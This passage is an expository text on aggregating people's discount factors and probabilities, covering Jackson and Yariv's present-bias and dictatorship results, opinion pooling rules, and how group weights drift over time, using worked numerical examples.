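The last column would have the same number in every row for Ana or Ben alone, but for the group it rises towards 0.9 because Ben's values shrink faster and soon hardly affect the average.

The group's plans therefore change with time. Suppose the town can have a benefit worth 10 to each of them next year, or one worth 14 the year after. Today these are worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.53 × 14 = 7.42, so the town plans to wait. A year later, the choice is between 10 at once and 14 in a year, which is now worth 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, so the town no longer wants to wait. Neither person has changed their mind, since Ana prefers waiting in both years and Ben in neither.

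A group has present bias when it is less patient about the present than about the future. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that every weighted sum of people's utilities is present-biased if everyone has the same continuous, increasing utility function for each period and at least two people with positive weights have different discount factors. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average present value of a benefit t years away is 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value. The group's discount factor is then ½ for the first year, ⅔ for the second and ¾ for the third. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting and often use it to describe individuals. Jackson and Yariv warn that someone who estimates a typical person's preferences from average behavior could find present bias in a population where nobody has it.

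### Why a constant rate requires a dictator

Jackson and Yariv also ask whether a rule other than a weighted sum could avoid the reversals. Their theorem has these conditions:

- Everyone evaluates the same stream of consumption, which has an amount between 0 and 1 in each of infinitely many periods.
- Each person adds up discounted utilities, using a factor strictly between 0 and 1 and an increasing, twice continuously differentiable utility function.
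- The group also has a twice continuously differentiable utility function for streams.
- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one stream at least as high as another, so does the group, and strictly higher if everyone does.
- Time consistency: the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if we delay both by one period and put the same amount in front of each. It also doesn't depend on periods in which the two streams are identical.

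The group must then use the discount factor of one of its members. If people with the same factor also have the same preferences, that member is a dictator. People who share a factor but differ in other ways can share power, for example by averaging their utility functions. The theorem applies to each profile separately, so different profiles can have different dictators.

The proof starts from a 1960 theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group with a continuous utility function must discount by a constant factor. Suppose Ana and Ben's group discounts by a factor of 0.7 a year. A project would give each of them 47 units of utility now, take away 140 next year and give them each 100 the year after.

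- Ana values it at 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 2.
- Ben values it at 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 2.
- The group values it at 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2.

Ben likes the immediate gain and Ana the late one, but the group rejects the project. Such a project exists for any group discount factor d that no member has. It adds d² − ε now, subtracts 2d next year and adds 1 the year after. Someone with discount factor δ values it at (δ − d)² − ε. If ε is small enough, this is positive for every member, but the group values it at −ε. If people have different utility functions, small changes to a constant level of consumption lead to the same conflict.

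The equally weighted sum accepts the project, because it values the third year at 0.53 instead of 0.49. It satisfies unanimity but does not discount at a constant rate. Jackson and Yariv consider rules that multiply each period's utility by a discount value and add up the results. They prove that if everyone has the same utility function, and this function can take any real value, such a rule satisfies unanimity only if it is a weighted sum of the members' discounted utilities. Any rule of this kind that satisfies unanimity is therefore either present-biased or dictatorial.

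The conflict is milder if the group only has to compare single benefits at different dates. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) shows that, in this setting, a rule for combining discount factors satisfies Pareto, a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and time consistency only if it is a geometric mean. For Ana and Ben with equal weights, the mean is √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, every year. But with this discount factor, the project with three payments is worth about −1.9, so the group would still reject it even though both of them want it.

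Majority voting avoids the reversals, because delaying two streams equally doesn't change how each person ranks them, but it can produce cycles. Suppose Cal has a discount factor of 0.7, and add an alternative project that gains 34 now, costs 85 next year and gains 50 the year after.

| | Original project | Alternative project | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.9) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Ben (0.5) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
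| Cal (0.7) | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The original project beats doing nothing, the alternative beats the original, and doing nothing beats the alternative, each by two votes to one. Cal, whose patience is between Ana's and Ben's, does not decide every vote. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over streams is intransitive whenever three or more people have the same utility function and no majority shares a discount factor. The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), reports intransitivity for non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

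### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose on behalf of others who differ in patience. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After each choice, the computer paired subjects at random and gave each of them one member's payoff from their partner's choice, so subjects' choices affected only other people's earnings. Subjects earned $39 on average, plus $5 for showing up.

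Real delays would have made it hard to control anyone's discount factor, so colored tokens represented the periods. A blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one δ cents and a gray one δ² cents, where δ was the member's assigned discount factor. In the main sessions, subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. One pair of choices used factors of 0.2 and 0.9 for two members and gave the third member 80 in every case.

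| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The options in the last two rows are those in the first two, delayed by one period. A subject who always picks the larger sum takes the early tokens in the first choice and the late ones in the second. More than a third of subjects did this.

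Over all such pairs, 75 percent of subjects were present-biased and only one subject was time consistent. The others were future-biased or inconsistent in mixed ways. Just under a third of all subjects acted as if they cared only about the sum of payoffs, and the rest also avoided inequality, mostly to a small degree.

In the main sessions, subjects' present bias came from the way they combined other people's payoffs. They couldn't have favored the present deliberately, because they didn't see any dates. Nobody had to wait for a payoff, so the experiment doesn't measure impatience. In control sessions, Jackson and Yariv showed subjects the tokens and discount factors, and the choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

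### Linear opinion pools

Probabilities raise a similar problem. A linear opinion pool gives each event the weighted average of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1 and are never negative. Gilboa and colleagues derived a related average from a restricted Pareto condition, but there is also a derivation that doesn't mention preferences. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, assumes at least three possible states and two conditions:

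- The group's probability for a state depends only on the members' probabilities for that state.
- If everyone gives a state probability zero, so does the group.

Suppose the region can approve the grant, refuse it or postpone the decision, and everyone moves all their probability for approval to refusal. Nobody's probability for postponement has changed, so the group's hasn't either. The group's new probability for refusal must therefore equal its old probabilities for approval and refusal combined. So adding probabilities and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling them separately and then adding. Since the group's probabilities can't be negative, only a weighted average has this property.

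Wagner credits Kevin McConway with a related result from 1981. Suppose we merge refusal and postponement into the single outcome "no grant this year", either before or after pooling. McConway showed that requiring such mergers to give the same result in either order is equivalent to pooling each event separately. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* extends the characterization of linear pools to many collections of events that leave out some combinations.

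Requiring a rule to pool each event separately resembles independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it doesn't imply a dictator. *Consensus in Motion* (2025), which derives linear pools for logically connected propositions, attributes the difference to allowing probabilities as inputs. Similar conditions lead to impossibility results in judgment aggregation, where people can only accept or reject each proposition.

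If only finitely many probabilities are available, one member must again be a dictator. Suppose everyone, including the group, must use multiples of 10 percent. If Ana raises her probability for a state by 10 points, the group's must rise by k times 10 points, where k is a whole number. By the addition property, raising hers from 0 to 100 percent raises the group's by k times 100 points. The members' values of k must add up to 1, because the group's probability reaches 100 percent when everyone's does. So one member's k is 1 and everyone else's is 0, which makes that member the dictator. Wagner presents a general version of this result for three or more states. The result doesn't apply to a group that can report 45 percent when its members report 40 and 50.

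### Losing agreement about independence

Let A be the event that the region approves the grant, and B the event that next summer is dry. Ana and Ben both consider the two events independent. Ana gives each a probability of 0.2 and Ben gives each 0.8.

| | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The group's probability of both A and B is 0.34, but it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if A and B were independent for the group. The group therefore treats approval as a sign of a dry summer, since its probability of B given A is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. Neither member believes in such a connection. The average resembles the belief of someone who doesn't know whether Ana or Ben is right and takes approval as evidence that Ben is.

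If Ana has weight w and Ben has 1 − w, the difference between the probability of both events and the product of their probabilities is

w(1 − w) × (Ana's A − Ben's A) × (Ana's B − Ben's B).

In this example, the formula gives ¼ × (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.09. If Ana and Ben disagree about both events, the result can be zero only if w is 0 or 1. For a larger group, we can give everyone except Ana the same beliefs as Ben. The formula still applies, with w as Ana's weight, so her weight must be 0 or 1. The same is true of everyone else, and exactly one person has a weight of 1.

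Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue*, and others obtained this result for linear pools. As Pennock and Wellman (2013) explain in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Christian Genest and Carl Wagner extended it in 1987 to a broader class of rules, in which the group's probability for each state is proportional to some function of the members' probabilities for that state. If there are at least five states and the group must preserve every independence on which its members agree, the rule is a dictatorship.

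The broader class includes the logarithmic opinion pool, which raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products to add up to 1. For Ana and Ben with equal weights, each of the four combinations of A and B gets √(0.04 × 0.64) = √(0.16 × 0.16) = 0.16 before rescaling and 0.25 after, so the two events stay independent.

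With more events, this pool can also fail to preserve independence. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that A and B are like two tosses of a fair coin, but disagree about whether a third event, C, would follow if both happened. Ana puts the probability at 90 percent and Ben at 10 percent. Their disagreement reduces the weight of "both A and B" to 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, while the other three combinations of A and B each keep a weight of 1. The group therefore gives "both" a probability of 0.6/3.6 = 1/6, although each member gives it ¼. A and B each have a group probability of 4/9, so if they were still independent, the probability of both would be (4/9)², or about 0.20.

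Genest and Wagner used their theorem to argue against preserving independence. Many of these independences are numerical coincidences with little meaning. Pennock and Wellman therefore consider only independence between the basic events being modeled, but this weaker requirement still conflicts with the other conditions if the group must also adopt any belief that everyone shares. The logarithmic pool does preserve a more limited kind of agreement. If everyone believes that knowing certain events makes all the others irrelevant to an event A, the group believes it too.

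Another approach is to choose a method for the case at hand. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, describes ways to preserve important independences in a single profile, without requiring one rule to work for every profile. For example, we could average Ana's and Ben's probabilities for A and B separately and then multiply. Such piecemeal methods need care when events are related. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two people's probabilities for A are 0.2 and 0.8, and their probabilities for B given A are 0.4 and 0.8. Averaging each pair and multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 as the probability that both events occur. If we instead start with B and average the probabilities of A given B, the result is 0.333, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

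### Learning before or after pooling

The result of linear pooling also depends on whether people update on evidence before or after they pool. Suppose Ana and Ben learn that the region has approved the grant. If they pool first and then update, the probability of a dry summer is 0.68, as before. If they update first, Ana still says 0.2 and Ben still says 0.8, so the average is 0.5.

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating everyone's probabilities on new evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* showed that, under certain regularity conditions, only logarithmic pools have this property. But the result of a logarithmic pool can change if states are merged before pooling, and Genest proved in 1984 that no rule can be consistent under both updating and merging without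 a dictator. Pennock and Wellman state the conditions of this theorem as unanimity, consistency under merging and consistency under updating. The first two make the pool linear, and a linear pool with fixed weights satisfies the third only if one person has all the weight. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves a similar result for continuous quantities: a linear pool satisfies a condition called generalized Bayesianity only if every weight is 0 or 1.

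Requiring that nobody can gain by exaggerating can also lead to dictatorship. If Ana's probability for an event is 60 percent and Ben's is 20, a linear pool with equal weights gives 40. By reporting 100 percent, Ana can move the group to 60, her true opinion. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) considers forecasts of a quantity and requires that nobody can gain from this kind of exaggeration about whether the quantity falls below a given level. Any rule that meets this requirement and also pools each event separately is a dictatorship.

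Switching to a logarithmic pool doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Ana's and Ben's honest reports then give about 38 percent, but Ana can raise this to 60 percent by reporting 90. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) uses a result about automated markets to derive an impossibility theorem about manipulating externally Bayesian pools. No pool has every desirable property, so the choice may depend on how the pool will be used. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) matches pooling rules to situations and stakes.

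### Weights that change

The reversals in discounting and the inconsistency in updating both come from using the same weights before and after something happens. In the grant example, Ana gave approval a probability of 0.2 and Ben gave it 0.8. If we multiply their equal weights by these probabilities and rescale, Ana has 20 percent of the weight and Ben has 80 percent. Averaging their updated opinions with the new weights gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, the same result as pooling their opinions before updating.

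This works for any linear pool. Let pᵢ(F) be person i's probability for the evidence F. After pooling, the group's probability for E given F is

(w₁p₁(E and F) + … + wₙpₙ(E and F)) / (w₁p₁(F) + … + wₙpₙ(F)).

Since pᵢ(E and F) = pᵢ(F) × pᵢ(E given F), the group's updated probability of E is an average of the members' updated probabilities, with weights proportional to wᵢpᵢ(F). The weights stay the same if everyone gave F the same probability. Otherwise, they shift towards the members who thought F more likely.

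For discounting, we multiply each person's weight by their discount factor every year. After one year, Ana's and Ben's weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64 to 36 percent. The town's discount factor for the next year is then 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76, as it had planned. When the town chooses between 10 now and 14 a year later, the 14 is worth about 0.76 × 14 ≈ 10.6 now, so the town waits as intended.

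The two methods are closely related. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) points out that averages of discount functions also describe one person who is unsure how to discount, for example because of an unknown risk. Suppose a project's annual survival rate is either 0.9 or 0.5, and both seem equally likely at first. If the project survives the first year, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the rate is 0.9 from 50 to 64 percent, which is also Ana's new weight.

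Changing weights don't contradict Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because their time consistency condition is about delaying two streams, not about carrying out a plan. Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, separate three properties:

- Stationarity: delaying two streams equally doesn't change which is better.
- Time invariance: the group has the same preferences at every date, measured from that date.
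- Time consistency, in their sense: a plan that is best today is still best later.

Stationarity and time invariance together imply time consistency, but a group can be time consistent without either, in which case its weights depend on the calendar date. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) similarly objects that Jackson and Yariv's constant weights and fixed common stream leave out the means of resolving conflicts over time. A group can also keep its weights constant and plan around its future reversals. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) studies this approach for decisions about when to stop, looking for a policy that the group will never want to abandon.

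### Drift towards one person

Repeated changes to the weights can leave one person with almost all the weight. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and predict whether the region will approve each application in a series. Ana always says 90 percent and Ben always says 30. Each approval multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by 3.

| Approvals in a row | Ana's weight relative to Ben's | Ana's share | Group's next prediction |
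|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 84% |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% | 89.8% |

If Ana's discount factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, Ana's weight relative to Ben's grows by a factor of 1.8 every year. If they start with equal weights, the ratio after ten years is 357 to 1, and Ana has 99.7 percent of the weight. If everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, this makes Ana a dictator on any set of up to 300 evenly spaced options. Strong Pareto still holds because Ben's weight never reaches zero, but it offers him little protection.

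For predictions, the drift is often desirable. Ana has predicted the approvals better than Ben, so a group that wants accurate forecasts should give her more weight. She can also lose her advantage. Each refusal multiplies Ben's weight relative to hers by 7, because he gave it a probability of 70 percent and she gave it 10 percent. Three refusals multiply it by 343, which would put him ahead even after five approvals.

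However, the drift can go too far if nobody is right. Suppose the region approves 60 of the next 100 applications. The equally weighted average predicts this rate exactly, while Ana and Ben are each off by 30 points. But the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is now 3⁶⁰/7⁴⁰, or about 1 to 150,000, so the group has almost completely adopted Ben's 30 percent. Under this rule, members lose more weight for confident errors, and Ana's were more confident. Bayes' rule treats the members' opinions as competing hypotheses, one of which is true, so it doesn't allow for the truth lying between them. A group that expects everyone to be partly wrong has a reason to keep its weights more equal, even though its updating will then be inconsistent.

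The drift towards patience is harder to defend as learning. Nothing in those ten years shows that 0.9 is a better discount factor than 0.5, and no later event can return Ben's weight to him. The best defense is that Ben agreed to the original plan, which gave him more influence over the early years because he cared more about them. But in year ten, he cares about that year as much as he once cared about the first. If the town had started planning then, he would have had half the weight instead of 0.3 percent, with the same preferences.

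The group could limit the drift, for example by never letting anyone's weight fall below 20 percent. Ben's weight would reach this limit in the third year. After that, the town's factor would stay at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 instead of rising towards 0.9 as planned, so the reversals would return in a milder form. The group has to choose between keeping its plans and keeping its weights, a choice that someone with a constant discount rate never faces. Millner and Heal argue that the members' choices can't settle which the group should keep.
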